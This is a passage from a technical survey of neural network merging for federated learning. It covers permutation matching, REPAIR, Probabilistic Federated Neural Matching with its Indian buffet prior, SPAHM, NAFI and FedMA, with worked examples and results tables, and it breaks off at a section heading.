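Matching can also help networks with a shared start. Singh and Jaggi trained four networks separately from the same random initial weights and averaged them only once, as in one-shot federated learning. The networks trained on different parts of MNIST, only one of which contained the digit 4, and had accuracies between 83.5% and 87.7%. Their plain average reached 80.6%, the matched average 93.6% and the ensemble 95.0%. The four networks had equal widths, so an exact solver would only have reordered their units. The 13-point gain from matching is therefore evidence that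 many units were out of place despite the shared start.

Liu and colleagues tested matching over many rounds as well, with ten local epochs per round:

| Data | Clients | FedAvg | Optimal transport | GAMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 81.0% | 69.8% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.0% | 46.4% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 45.9% | 1.0% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 44.4% | 1.0% | 46.0% |

Optimal transport did worse than no matching, and on CIFAR-100 it did no better than guessing. The broadcast already puts all clients' units in the same order, so the method probably made matching mistakes that disrupted that order.

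GAMF improved on FedAvg by two to four points, and by almost six with 20 clients on CIFAR-10, from 65.7% to 71.4%. Some units may therefore fall out of order even in repeated rounds. But GAMF also gives every client the same weight in the average, whereas FedAvg normally weights clients by their number of examples, and this could account for part of the difference. Moon, which changes the clients' local training without reordering units, reached 82.8% and 72.4% on CIFAR-10, practically the same as GAMF. Combining the two gave 84.9% and 73.4%. GAMF took about 50% longer than optimal transport (18 hours instead of 12 with ten clients on CIFAR-10).

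### Whether a suitable order exists

If the average of matched networks performs poorly, the algorithm may have missed the right order of hidden units, or there may be no such order. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that if the networks are wide enough, most solutions that SGD finds belong to a set in which hidden units can be reordered so that no loss barrier remains between any two solutions. They proved this for untrained networks with random weights and one very wide hidden layer. For trained networks they relied on experiments, partly because searching through all the orders is impossible.

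Sharma and colleagues point out that the conjecture can mean two things. In the weak version, each pair of networks has an order that removes the barrier between them, but network A may need one order to match B and another to match C. In the strong version, each network has one order that works with all the others. Averaging three or more clients requires the strong version, but nearly all the evidence concerns pairs. Sharma and colleagues found that matching two networks to a third, unrelated one lowered the barrier between the two, and lowered it further when the networks were wider. They also found that the order that matches two trained networks also matches their earlier versions throughout training, so a server might be able to reuse an order over several rounds.

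The best-known experimental support comes from *Git Re-Basin*, which tests weight matching, activation matching and a third method that learns the order by gradient descent on the loss of the averaged network. The learned order gave the best results but took far longer to compute. All three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks trained on MNIST, and with weight matching or the learned order, the averaged network had a lower test loss than either original. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed the barrier between two 20-layer residual networks (ResNet20) when they were wide enough. On ImageNet, the barrier shrank by 67%.

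Matching failed to remove the barrier between ResNet20 or VGG-16 networks of standard width on CIFAR-10, and the barrier shrank only as the networks became wider. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) notes that the zero barrier was for ResNet20 networks at a width setting of 32, and that even a later method that searches by gradient descent left a small barrier between two-layer networks on CIFAR-10. Federated clients often need small networks, so the favourable results may not apply to them. Ito and colleagues showed that width also helps without any matching when networks are very wide.

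*Git Re-Basin* also includes a test that resembles federated learning. One ResNet20 was trained on 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and 80% of those from the other 50, and a second was trained on the rest. After weight matching, the best weighted average of their parameters had a lower test loss than either network, though not a higher accuracy, and did far better than averaging without matching. An ensemble of the two networks and a single network trained on all the data did better still.

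There is some evidence against the conjecture. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports that a notable barrier remained between convolutional networks after reordering, and that SGD with a large learning rate seemed to reach genuinely different solutions. *Git Re-Basin* itself gives an example of two solutions that no reordering connects without a barrier. That example uses hand-constructed weights, however, and the conjecture covers only solutions that SGD is likely to find.

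Failed searches cannot refute the conjecture either, because there are too many orders to try them all. Theory has advanced mainly for small networks. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied ReLU networks with two layers of weights, trained to imitate another network. They showed that as width grows, the barrier after reordering follows a double-descent curve, falling, then rising for a while, then falling again. In November 2026, *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* still described the idea as a conjecture with empirical support.

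### Restoring the variance of activations

Variance collapse can also make the average of matched networks perform poorly. At the typical correlation of 0.4 between matched units, averaging removes 30% of a first-layer unit's variance. If every layer lost the same share, less than 3% would remain after ten layers.

Jordan and colleagues correct this with a method called REPAIR, which rescales and shifts each hidden unit of the averaged network. For an equal average, it gives the unit's input $X$ the mean and standard deviation

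$$\mathbb{E}[X] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X_1] + \mathbb{E}[X_2]}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{std}(X) = \frac{\mathrm{std}(X_1) + \mathrm{std}(X_2)}{2}$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the inputs to the matched units in the original networks. With a correlation of 0.4, this means multiplying a first-layer unit's variation by $1/\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 1.2. For deeper layers, Jordan and colleagues pass about 5,000 training examples through the averaged network to measure the correction. They then build it into the weights, so the network keeps its original architecture.

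| Networks | Matched average | With REPAIR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet20 at 8 times the usual width, batch normalization, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet20 at 8 times the usual width, layer normalization, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | under 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet50 at twice the usual width, ImageNet | under 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet18 networks had an accuracy of 95.5%, so REPAIR removed nearly all of the loss in accuracy. On ImageNet, the average of two ResNet50 networks remained about 20 points less accurate than the originals.

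The two ResNet20 rows explain why Singh and Jaggi could not average standard residual networks without a large loss, whereas *Git Re-Basin* reported no barrier. The networks in *Git Re-Basin* used layer normalization, which recomputes the mean and variance of the activations for every input and so partly restores the variance. Standard residual networks use batch normalization, which applies stored values after training, so the loss of variance accumulates from layer to layer.

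REPAIR also raised the accuracy of C²M³ on the five residual networks from 40% to 69%. These results are weaker support for the conjecture than they might seem, because rescaling units goes beyond reordering them, as Jordan and colleagues acknowledge. REPAIR also needs data, so in federated learning the clients would have to supply the means and variances, which would add communication.

### Progressive alignment

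In *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026) shuffled the units of a fully connected network, a VGG11 and a ResNet18, then tested whether several algorithms could restore the original order. Weight matching and their own method both returned every unit to its correct place. However, units in separately trained networks may not have exact counterparts, as they do in a shuffled copy.

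Their method visits the layers from input to output and repeats this at falling temperatures $\tau$. At each layer it computes a matrix $C$ of similarities in incoming and outgoing weights, as *Git Re-Basin* does, and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the best permutation $\hat P$. It does not adopt this permutation immediately but sets

$$P = \hat P\,\big[\tau M^{\langle\tau\rangle} + (1-\tau)I\big], \qquad M = \hat P^{\top}C$$

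Here $M^{\langle\tau\rangle}$ is the matrix $M$ with its singular values, which measure the strength of its main patterns, raised to the power $\tau$. A $\tau$ below 1 brings these strengths closer together. At $\tau = 1$ the layer keeps all the similarities, including those that support other pairings, and they affect the matching of neighbouring layers. At $\tau = 0$ only $\hat P$ remains. The experiments used only three temperatures, 1, 0.5 and 0, and then ran ordinary weight matching from the input to the output.

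Horioka and colleagues then tested the method on separately trained neural radiance fields, networks that store a three-dimensional scene in their weights and produce images of it from any viewpoint. For each of eight scenes, they averaged two networks with different starting weights and compared the resulting images with the correct ones. They measured image quality in decibels. An increase of 3 decibels cuts the mean squared error by about half.

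| Method | Image quality of the equal average |
|---|---|
| No matching | 6.2 dB |
| Weight matching, random layer order | 11.1 dB |
| Weight matching, input to output | 10.6 dB |
| Progressive alignment | 14.4 dB |
| Activation matching | 16.2 dB |

Matching from input to output did not help by itself, so the improvement came mainly from keeping the pairings soft at first. Without the step that evens out the singular values, quality was only 12.7 dB. The images from the averaged networks were still slightly blurred. Activation matching still outperformed every weight-only method, but it requires sample camera positions and rays, so a federated server would need comparable inputs from its clients.

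## Bayesian matching with a global model of unknown size

A permutation pairs every hidden unit of one client with a unit of the other, even when no suitable match exists. Clients with different data learn partly different units. If client A has a unit for vertical strokes and client B has none, a one-to-one matching still pairs A's stroke unit with something, perhaps B's unit for loops. Averaging the two weakens both patterns and mixes up the classes they support, just as averaging misaligned units does.

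Keeping every unit of every client would avoid pairing units that don't match, but 25 clients with 100 units each would produce a layer of 2,500 units. Optimal transport can combine layers of different widths, but Xiao and Cheng (2023) point out in *Bayesian Federated Neural Matching That Completes Full Information* that it fixes the number of global units in advance, which works poorly when clients are very different.

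Yurochkin and colleagues introduced Probabilistic Federated Neural Matching (PFNM) in 2019. It either matches a client unit to an existing global unit or creates a new one. These decisions determine the width of the combined layer, which lies between the width of the widest client layer and the total number of client units.

### A model of how client units arise

PFNM uses a probability model of the clients' weights that assumes an unlimited number of global units. Each unit is represented by a vector $\theta_i$ of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, with 795 entries for an MNIST network with one hidden layer. Each $\theta_i$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$ in each coordinate.

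A Beta process attaches a probability $q_i$ to each global unit, which is the chance that any given client has it:

$$c_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\gamma_0, 1), \qquad q_i = c_1c_2\cdots c_i$$

With $\gamma_0 = 1$, the factors $c_i$ are uniform between 0 and 1, so the probabilities $q_i$ average 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A larger $\gamma_0$ makes them fall more slowly. Each client then has global unit $i$ with probability $q_i$, independently of the other clients and units. This second step is called a Bernoulli process, and the two steps together are called a Beta-Bernoulli process.

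Finally, the client's version of a global unit is a noisy copy. If unit $l$ of client $j$ is a copy of global unit $i$, its weights $v_{jl}$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\theta_i$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$. The noise represents the effects of limited data and differences between the clients' datasets. The copies are in no particular order, so permutation symmetry is part of the model.

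The server receives only the vectors $v_{jl}$. It has to infer how many global units there are, what their weights are, and which one each client unit is a copy of.

### The Indian buffet process

An equivalent description does not use the probabilities $q_i$. In *Infinite Latent Feature Models and the Indian Buffet Process*, Griffiths and Ghahramani imagined customers who enter an Indian restaurant one after another and choose from a buffet of infinitely many dishes. In PFNM, the customers are clients and the dishes are global units. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, $\gamma_0$ on average. Customer $j$ takes each previously chosen dish $i$ with probability $m_i/j$, where $m_i$ is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then takes some new dishes, $\gamma_0/j$ on average.

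Popular dishes therefore become more popular, and new dishes become rarer. With $\gamma_0 = 100$, the second client shares about half of the first client's units and adds about 50 new ones, for a total of 150. The expected total for $J$ clients is $\gamma_0(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1J)$, which gives 293 global units for ten clients and 382 for 25.

Griffiths and Ghahramani derived the process from a finite model with $K$ possible features, each with a probability drawn from $\mathrm{Beta}(\gamma_0/K, 1)$. If $m$ of the other $N-1$ objects have a feature, the last object has it with probability

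$$\frac{m + \gamma_0/K}{N + \gamma_0/K}$$

and this tends to $m/N$ as $K$ grows without limit. Thibaux and Jordan (2007), in *Hierarchical Beta Processes and the Indian Buffet Process*, identified the Beta process as the source of the probabilities behind the buffet.

The order of the customers does not affect the probability of a pattern of shared dishes, as long as the order of the dishes is also ignored. PFNM relies on this to treat any client as the last to arrive and reassign that client's units.

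Griffiths and Ghahramani tested the process on 100 photographs that contained up to four everyday objects. Their algorithm found about seven features. The four most common indicated exactly which objects were present, and the other three captured small differences in the objects' positions. Similarly, the model could create a new global unit for a hidden unit that is only a variation of an existing one.

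In PFNM, the process works more as an adjustable penalty than as a realistic description. The parameter $\gamma_0$ is also the average number of units per client under the model. Yurochkin and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments, although every client had 100 units per layer, and found that accuracy hardly depended on this choice.

### Estimating a global unit

Once the server knows which client units belong to global unit $i$, the most probable value of $\theta_i$ is a weighted mean. Write $r_0 = 1/\sigma_0^2$ and $r_j = 1/\sigma_j^2$ for the inverse variances. Then

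$$\hat\theta_i = \frac{r_0\mu_0 + \sum r_j v_{jl}}{r_0 + \sum r_j}$$

where the sums run over the client units assigned to $i$. Units with less noise count for more, and the prior mean $\mu_0$ acts like one additional unit with inverse variance $r_0$. Clients without a matching unit do not enter the formula at all, so they cannot dilute the result. In the experiments all clients had the same noise variance, and the estimate therefore ignored how many examples each client held, unlike FedAvg.

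### Joining an old unit or opening a new one

Finding the best assignment for all clients at once is NP-hard, so PFNM improves one client's assignment at a time:

1. It picks a client $j$ at random and removes that client's units from the global units.
2. It scores each of these units for joining every remaining global unit and for opening a new one.
3. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total score. Two units of the same client cannot join the same global unit.
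4. The procedure repeats with other clients until the assignments stop changing.

Let $v$ be the weights of the unit in question. For an existing global unit $i$, let $m_i$ be the number of units it has from other clients, $S_i$ the sum of these units' weights, each multiplied by its inverse variance, and $R_i$ the sum of $r_0$ and their inverse variances. The score for joining is

$$\frac{\|r_0\mu_0 + S_i + r_jv\|^2}{R_i + r_j} - \frac{\|r_0\mu_0 + S_i\|^2}{R_i} + 2\log\frac{m_i}{J-m_i}$$

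and the score for opening the client's $k$-th new unit is

$$\frac{\|r_0\mu_0 + r_jv\|^2}{r_0 + r_j} - \frac{\|r_0\mu_0\|^2}{r_0} - 2\log\frac{k}{\gamma_0/J}$$

The first two terms of each score measure how well the weights fit. Completing the square turns those for joining into

$$r_j\|v\|^2 - \frac{R_ir_j}{R_i+r_j}\,\|v-\hat\theta_i\|^2$$

The term $r_j\|v\|^2$ is the same wherever the client unit is assigned, so it does not affect the choice. The rest is the squared distance between the client unit and the current estimate of the global unit, and a shorter distance gives a higher score. For a new unit, $\mu_0$ replaces $\hat\theta_i$ and $r_0$ replaces $R_i$. If $\sigma_0^2$ is large, $r_0$ is small, so a new unit can lie far from $\mu_0$ with little reduction in its score.

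The logarithms come from the buffet process. With 25 clients, joining a global unit adds 6.4 to the score if all 24 other clients share it, adds 2.8 if 20 do, and subtracts 6.4 if only one does. With $\gamma_0 = 1$, opening a first new unit subtracts 6.4, the second subtracts 7.8, and the tenth subtracts 11.0, so the penalty grows with each new unit a client adds.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that each unit has only one weight, the prior mean is 0, both variances are 1, $\gamma_0 = 1$, and there are two clients. The first client has a unit at 2, which by itself gives a global unit at $2/(1+1) = 1$. The second client has a unit at 1.8. Its score for joining is

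$$\frac{(2+1.8)^2}{3} - \frac{2^2}{2} + 2\log\frac{1}{2-1} = 4.81 - 2 + 0 = 2.81$$

and its score for opening a new unit is

$$\frac{1.8^2}{2} - 0 - 2\log\frac{1}{1/2} = 1.62 - 1.39 = 0.23$$

so it joins. If its weight is −1.8 instead, the score for joining falls to $0.2^2/3 - 2 = -1.99$. The score for a new unit is still 0.23, because it depends only on the square of the weight.

| Second client's unit | Joining | Opening a new unit | Resulting global units |
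|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.81 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| −1.8 | −1.99 | 0.23 | 1 and −0.9 |

A forced match between 2 and −1.8 would have produced a global unit at 0.07, which represents neither. The global unit at 1.27 lies well below 1.9, the mean of 2 and 1.8, because the prior counts as a third unit at 0. With a prior variance of 10, the prior would count as a tenth of a unit, and the global unit would lie at 1.81.

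The noise variance determines how different two matched units may be. In the example, the second client's unit joins if its weight is between −0.51 and 8.51, which is very permissive. With a noise variance of 0.1 for both clients, the weight must be between 1.12 and 3.28.

### Between an average and an ensemble

If every unit is matched in every client, PFNM takes an ordinary average of the matched networks, shrunk slightly towards the prior mean. If no units are matched, and if the prior mean is 0 and all clients have the same noise variance, then the global layer contains all the client units, each shrunk by the same factor. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, ignoring the output biases, the global model's scores are then a positive multiple of the sum of the clients' scores, so it predicts the same classes as an ensemble that averages scores.

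If the prior is weak, a unit that only one of 25 clients has keeps almost its full outgoing weights, whereas an ensemble would scale its contribution by 1/25. This could help when only one client has seen a particular class, but it also gives a poorly trained unit full influence on the combined model.

### Several hidden layers

For deeper networks, PFNM matches the layers from the output back to the input, the opposite direction from Singh and Jaggi. The outgoing weights of the last hidden layer connect to the classes, whose order is the same for every client, so the server can compare these weights directly. Matching this layer assigns each client unit to a global unit. The server can then put the outgoing weights of the layer below in the global order and match that layer in the same way.

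In the middle layers, the comparison uses only outgoing weights. The lowest hidden layer also uses its incoming weights, because the inputs have a fixed order too. Yurochkin and colleagues chose to match the layers from the top down because the length of a unit's vector, which equals the number of global units in the layer above, is then known at each step.

A client usually lacks some of these global units, and PFNM fills in zeros for the client's weights to them. If the global layer above has 150 units and a client has 100 of them, 50 entries in each of the client's vectors are zeros. These zeros affect both the comparison and the average. Suppose A and B have the same unit, but A connects it with weight 0.8 to a unit in the next layer that B lacks. The global unit then receives a weight of about 0.4 for this connection, although B's model provides no evidence against 0.8. Like Singh and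 Jaggi's method, the procedure is greedy and never revisits a layer to correct a wrong match.

### Further rounds

PFNM can combine models that clients trained separately, in a single round. When more communication is possible, the server sends each client only the global units that it matched to that client's own units in the previous round:

$$v_{jl}^{t+1} = \sum_i B_{il}^{j,t}\,\theta_i^t$$

Here $B_{il}^{j,t}$ is 1 if the server assigned unit $l$ of client $j$ to global unit $i$ in round $t$, and 0 otherwise. A client with 100 units therefore keeps 100 units, however wide the global layer becomes. Unlike in FedAvg, clients can start a round from different networks. Two clients start with identical weights only in the units they share, and a client does not train the global units it lacks. The server rematches the units after each round, which can change the number of global units.

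### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Yurochkin and colleagues divided MNIST and CIFAR-10 among up to 30 clients, either evenly or in shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 0.5$, and repeated every experiment ten times. Each client trained a fully connected network with 100 units per layer for ten epochs. They compared PFNM with individual client models, ensembles, FedAvg with shared initialization, and k-means, a clustering method that sorts vectors into a fixed number of groups. FedAvg without shared initialization did much worse than all the other methods.

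With one hidden layer and one round, PFNM consistently outperformed the client models and FedAvg. It came close to the ensemble's accuracy and sometimes exceeded it, with far fewer units. Unlike PFNM, k-means lost accuracy on the non-IID data, possibly because it can put several units from the same client into one group and average away their differences. K-means also requires the number of groups to be set in advance. Yurochkin and colleagues used 50 per client, up to a maximum of 500.

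With several hidden layers, ten clients and one round, PFNM still outperformed FedAvg. It was slightly worse than the ensemble, mostly for deeper networks on CIFAR-10. The experiments used networks with up to six layers.

In the multi-round experiments, 25 clients trained for up to 20 rounds on IID data and up to 50 rounds on non-IID data. PFNM eventually outperformed the ensemble in every case. It needed far fewer rounds than FedAvg to reach a given accuracy, and its global network shrank over time. With two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped temporarily when the network shrank sharply.

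The comparison with FedAvg was not entirely fair. PFNM's clients used AMSGrad, which adapts the step size for each weight, while FedAvg's clients used plain SGD with the same nominal learning rates, 0.01 for MNIST and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. Rates that suit AMSGrad can be much too low for SGD; McMahan and colleagues had used 0.1 in their two-seed experiment on MNIST. PFNM's combined network could also exceed the 100 units per layer to which FedAvg's was limited. These differences, rather than the matching, may explain some of PFNM's advantage in accuracy and in the number of rounds.

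Later figures from Xiao and Cheng are more informative in this respect, because they list a single optimizer for all the MNIST networks. They combined networks that clients had trained on non-IID parts of MNIST:

| Clients | Hidden layers | Client models, mean | FedAvg, shared start | Optimal transport | PFNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 71.9% | 75.5% | 81.4% | 83.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 69.4% | 75.0% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
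| 25 | 1 | 68.0% | 75.5% | 82.5% | 84.9% |
| 30 | 1 | 65.9% | 73.4% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| 10 | 2 | 73.2% | 66.6% | 83.8% | 79.1% |
| 10 | 3 | 70.3% | 52.0% | 67.6% | 60.7% |

With one hidden layer, PFNM was eight to ten points better than FedAvg. Optimal transport, which cannot add units, came within one to three points of PFNM, so most of the gain seems to come from matching and only a little from the flexible size. With three hidden layers, PFNM was worse than the average client model. The zeros for missing units and the greedy order may contribute, though Yurochkin and colleagues had found much smaller losses with depth.

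The PFNM paper describes several limitations. The method assumes that the client models already perform reasonably well, and on CIFAR-10 it fell further behind the ensemble as more clients shared the data and each had fewer examples. The matching uses no labels or other supervision, though supervision might help when the client models are poor. The 2019 version did not cover convolutional or recurrent networks.

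The noise variance is also hard to choose in practice. Yurochkin and colleagues set it using the training data, but PFNM was meant for a server that has only the client models and so has no such data for tuning. The variance's value had almost no effect with IID data and one hidden layer, but it had more effect with non-IID data.

Matching took 40 seconds for 30 clients on MNIST and 500 seconds on CIFAR-10, using two processor cores. The time does not depend on the number of training examples, but if no units match, the global layer grows with every client, which slows the Hungarian algorithm.

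### Other kinds of model

Other models besides neural networks also have units without a fixed order. A topic model, for example, describes documents by a set of topics whose numbering is arbitrary. *Statistical Model Aggregation via Parameter Matching* (Yurochkin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) generalized the approach to such models under the name SPAHM. It works with any distribution from the exponential family, a large class that includes the normal distribution.

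SPAHM also changes the score. PFNM evaluates an assignment at the single most probable value of each global unit, while SPAHM averages over all possible values. In the normal case with equal noise for all clients, this adds the following term for each coordinate:

$$\log\frac{m_i + \sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}{1 + m_i + \sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}$$

with $m_i = 0$ for a new unit. In the one-dimensional example, the score of the unit at 1.8 changes from 2.81 to 2.41 for joining and from 0.23 to −0.46 for opening a new unit. The balance shifts towards joining by 0.29, which matters little for one weight. If the variances stayed at 1, the shift for an MNIST unit with 795 numbers would be 229, far more than the few points that the buffet process contributes. PFNM leaves this term out.

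Averaging over the global units also lets SPAHM estimate the prior mean and the variances from the client models alone, by alternating between matching units and updating these estimates. It estimates the noise variance, for example, from how far matched units lie from their common mean. No step lowers the probability of the assignment, so the procedure converges, though not necessarily to the best assignment.

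Yurochkin and colleagues tested SPAHM on three kinds of model:

- **Topics in books.** They found 25 topics in each of 40 books by clustering word vectors, and SPAHM merged the resulting 1,000 topics into 155. Its coherence score was −2.1, compared with −4.6 for an established method that processed all the books together (higher is better). It took 40 seconds instead of 16 hours.
- **Temperature forecasts.** Each of the 50 US states had its own model, a sparse Gaussian process with 50 reference points. After SPAHM had combined them into about 289 points, the error across the whole country fell from 14.6 to 8.9, while the error within a model's own state rose slightly, from 5.5 to 5.9. Giving each state 300 points of its own did not help across the country (15.8), so the gain came from sharing.
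- **Movements.** Two people performed exercises while sensors recorded them, and a separate hidden Markov model for each person divided the recordings into 9 and 13 types of movement. SPAHM combined these into 14. It correctly left an exercise that only one person had performed without a partner.

SPAHM matches only across clients, so it cannot merge components of the same client's model. In the movement data, one person's model had split toe-touches into several types, and SPAHM paired these with the other person's twists. PFNM has the same restriction. If one client represents a feature with two units and another with one, at least one of the first client's two units has to join a different global unit or start a new one.

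Later federated methods avoid fixing other quantities in advance. *DPMM-CFL* (2025) infers the number of groups of similar clients and applies ordinary federated averaging within each group. It uses a Dirichlet process, which puts each client in exactly one group, whereas the buffet process lets a client have many units. In *Federated Prompt-Tuning with Heterogeneous and Incomplete Multimodal Client Data* (2026), the server aligns prompts in a shared pool whose size changes from round to round. These prompts are small sets of trainable inputs to a pretrained model.

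### Two proposed corrections

In *Probabilistic Federated Learning of Neural Networks Incorporated with Global Posterior Information*, Xiao and Cheng (2020) objected that PFNM uses only a point estimate of each unit and ignores its uncertainty. Their method, GPI-FNM, adds a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty compares the distribution of each global unit with those of the client units assigned to it. A coefficient $\varepsilon$ sets the penalty's strength, and $\varepsilon = 0$ gives PFNM.

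The derivation may contain an error. The divergence between two normal distributions should depend on the distance between their means, here the global unit and the client unit, but the formula that Xiao and Cheng use has the distance between the global unit and the prior mean $\mu_0$. In the one-dimensional example, this penalizes the good match between 2 and 1.8 more than the bad match between 2 and −1.8, because the good match leaves the global unit farther from zero. A small $\varepsilon$ would limit the harm.

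Xiao and Cheng tested GPI-FNM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with IID data and with Dirichlet shares at $\alpha = 0.4$. It was more accurate than PFNM throughout, with a larger gap for deeper networks, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied less from round to round. But they report these gains only in plots, and they chose the best $\varepsilon$ separately for each number of clients or layers. Since $\varepsilon = 0$ gives PFNM, this choice favours GPI-FNM even if the penalty has no real benefit.

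Xiao and Cheng's second correction, NAFI, first appeared in 2022 and responds to a more serious criticism. They argue that PFNM's score depends only on the length of the client unit's weight vector, so it cannot distinguish one global unit from another. The one-dimensional example contradicts this. A client unit at 1.8 scores 2.81 for joining a global unit formed from 2, but −1.99 for joining one formed from −2. Their proof treats the probability of the client unit as a constant, although it depends on the global unit being considered.

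NAFI may improve the matching for a different reason. It adds $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the distribution of a global unit before and after the client unit joins it. For vectors with $d$ coordinates, this divergence is

$$\frac12\left[d\left(\frac{r_j}{R_i} - \log\Big(1+\frac{r_j}{R_i}\Big)\right) + \frac{r_j^2}{R_i+r_j}\,\|v-\hat\theta_i\|^2\right]$$

The second part penalizes distance, which PFNM already does. The first part is larger when few client units support the global unit, and largest for a new one. With all variances at 1, it is 0.15 per coordinate for a new unit and 0.05 for joining a global unit with one member, which gives totals of 122 and 38 for an MNIST unit. The penalty therefore discourages new units, much as SPAHM's additional term does. This agrees with the finding that NAFI's global networks were always smaller than PFNM's.

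On the MNIST networks with one hidden layer, NAFI reached between 86.2% and 87.3%. Its average gain over PFNM was 2.8 points, although the paper's text gives 4%. With two and three hidden layers, it reached 84.6% and 72.0%, gains of 5.5 and 11.3 points over PFNM, and also outperformed optimal transport.

For convolutional networks, Xiao and Cheng used versions of both methods that match one layer at a time. On CIFAR-10, NAFI's average gain was 2.2 points. The largest differences outside MNIST came from U-Net, a network used here to mark which pixels of an image belong to a car. The quality measure was the Dice coefficient, which is 100% when the marked and true areas coincide. With 8 clients, NAFI reached 96.5%, PFNM 90.3% and FedAvg 53.3%. With 16 clients, the results were 83.5%, 75.5% and 42.6%, respectively.

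These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Xiao and Cheng tried values of $\lambda$ from $10^{-8}$ to 1 and reported the best result. Accuracy varied little over most of that range but dropped sharply at $\lambda = 1$. The gains for networks with two and three hidden layers are probably too large for picking the best result to explain them entirely.

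## Matching one layer at a time in deep networks

The 2019 version of PFNM handled only fully connected networks. Wang and colleagues extended it to convolutional networks by treating each channel as a unit and listing all its filter weights in one vector. In a layer with 64 input channels and 3 by 3 filters, this vector has 576 entries. The clients first trained their networks completely. The server then matched and averaged the layers one at a time, starting at the input.

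With LeNet, a convolutional network with four layers of weights, this worked well on MNIST and clearly outperformed one round of FedAvg. With VGG-9, which has nine layers, it was hardly better than plain averaging on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues suspect that matching the layers in sequence leads to a poor overall solution. CIFAR-10 is also harder than MNIST, so the two tests do not isolate the effect of depth, though there are reasons to expect that depth matters.

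Pairing mistakes accumulate with depth. Suppose the server pairs 90% of the units in each layer correctly, independently of the other layers. The probability that a chain of units is paired correctly in every layer is then 73% for LeNet's three hidden layers and 43% for VGG-9's eight. In practice, a mistake in one layer also distorts the comparison in the next, so the probability would fall faster with depth.

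Averaging also changes the features, even when every unit is matched correctly. Each client trained its later layers to use its own earlier features, and matched units in separately trained networks are similar but not identical. Averaging them therefore reduces their variance, and the loss grows with the number of clients. If matched units have a correlation of 0.4, averaging leaves 70% of a unit's variance with two clients and 44% with 16.

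### Freezing and retraining

Federated Matched Averaging (FedMA), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, lets the clients adapt to each averaged layer before the server combines the next one:

1. The clients train complete networks and send the server the weights of the first layer only.
2. The server matches the units with PFNM's score, averages those that match and opens new global units for those that do not.
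3. It sends the combined layer to all clients. They freeze it, which means that they no longer change its weights, and train all the later layers further on their own data.
4. The clients send their second layer, and the server repeats the procedure up to the last hidden layer.
5. The server averages the output layer without matching, because the classes have the same order everywhere.

After step 3, the second layer of every client receives the same features in the same order. The server can therefore compare second-layer weights across clients directly, so it only has to solve one-layer problems, which PFNM handles well. The later layers also learn to work with the averaged features, including any that a wrong pairing has blurred, but retraining cannot recover a feature that the average has lost.

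For the output layer, the server weights each client by its share of the examples of each class. If client $k$ has $n_{kc}$ of the $n_c$ examples of class $c$, the weight from hidden unit $l$ to that class becomes

$$U_{lc} = \sum_k \frac{n_{kc}}{n_c}\,U_{lc}^{k}$$

Suppose three clients hold the same number of images, but the first has 90 images of cats, the second has 10 and the third has none. Their weights from some hidden unit to the class "cat" are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4. FedMA's output weight is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78, while FedAvg's is 0.33.

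This step counteracts the drift of output weights on clients that lack a class, because FedMA leaves those clients out of the average for that class. Some of FedMA's advantage on non-IID data may therefore be unrelated to the order of hidden units. Wang, Yurochkin and colleagues (2019) credit the method's success on deep networks to the combination of matching and local retraining in their summary for general readers, *Layer-wise federated learning with FedMA*. But they compare FedMA with FedAvg and FedProx, neither of which freezes layers or weights the output layer by class, so this comparison does not measure how much matching contributes by itself.

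### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network is harder to match because its hidden-to-hidden matrix $H$ changes on both sides when units change places. To match the matrices of clients A and B, the server would have to solve

$$\min_P \big\|P^\top H_A P - H_B\big\|^2$$

Each entry of $H$ connects two units, so how well a unit matches its partner depends on how the server pairs all the other units. Finding the best pairing is a quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard even for a single layer.

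Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by finding $P$ from the input-to-hidden weights $W$ alone, since the same permutation reorders them. They use the ordinary one-layer procedure, then apply $P$ to both sides of $H$ before averaging. For an LSTM, they stack all the input-to-hidden weight matrices so that each hidden unit still gets a single position.

The shortcut ignores most of the weights that distinguish the units. Wang and colleagues tested an LSTM in which each of the 256 hidden units had 32 weights from the input and 1,024 from the hidden units. Two units with similar input weights but different roles in the network's memory could easily end up in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues suggest that approximate methods from optimal transport might take $H$ into account, but they did not try this.

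### Repeated passes

One pass through the network gives a complete model, but it was less accurate than a model trained on pooled data, so Wang and colleagues added a variant that repeats the pass. Before each new pass, the clients rebuild networks of their original size from their matched global units, as in PFNM, so later passes no longer combine unrelated networks.

### Results on images and text

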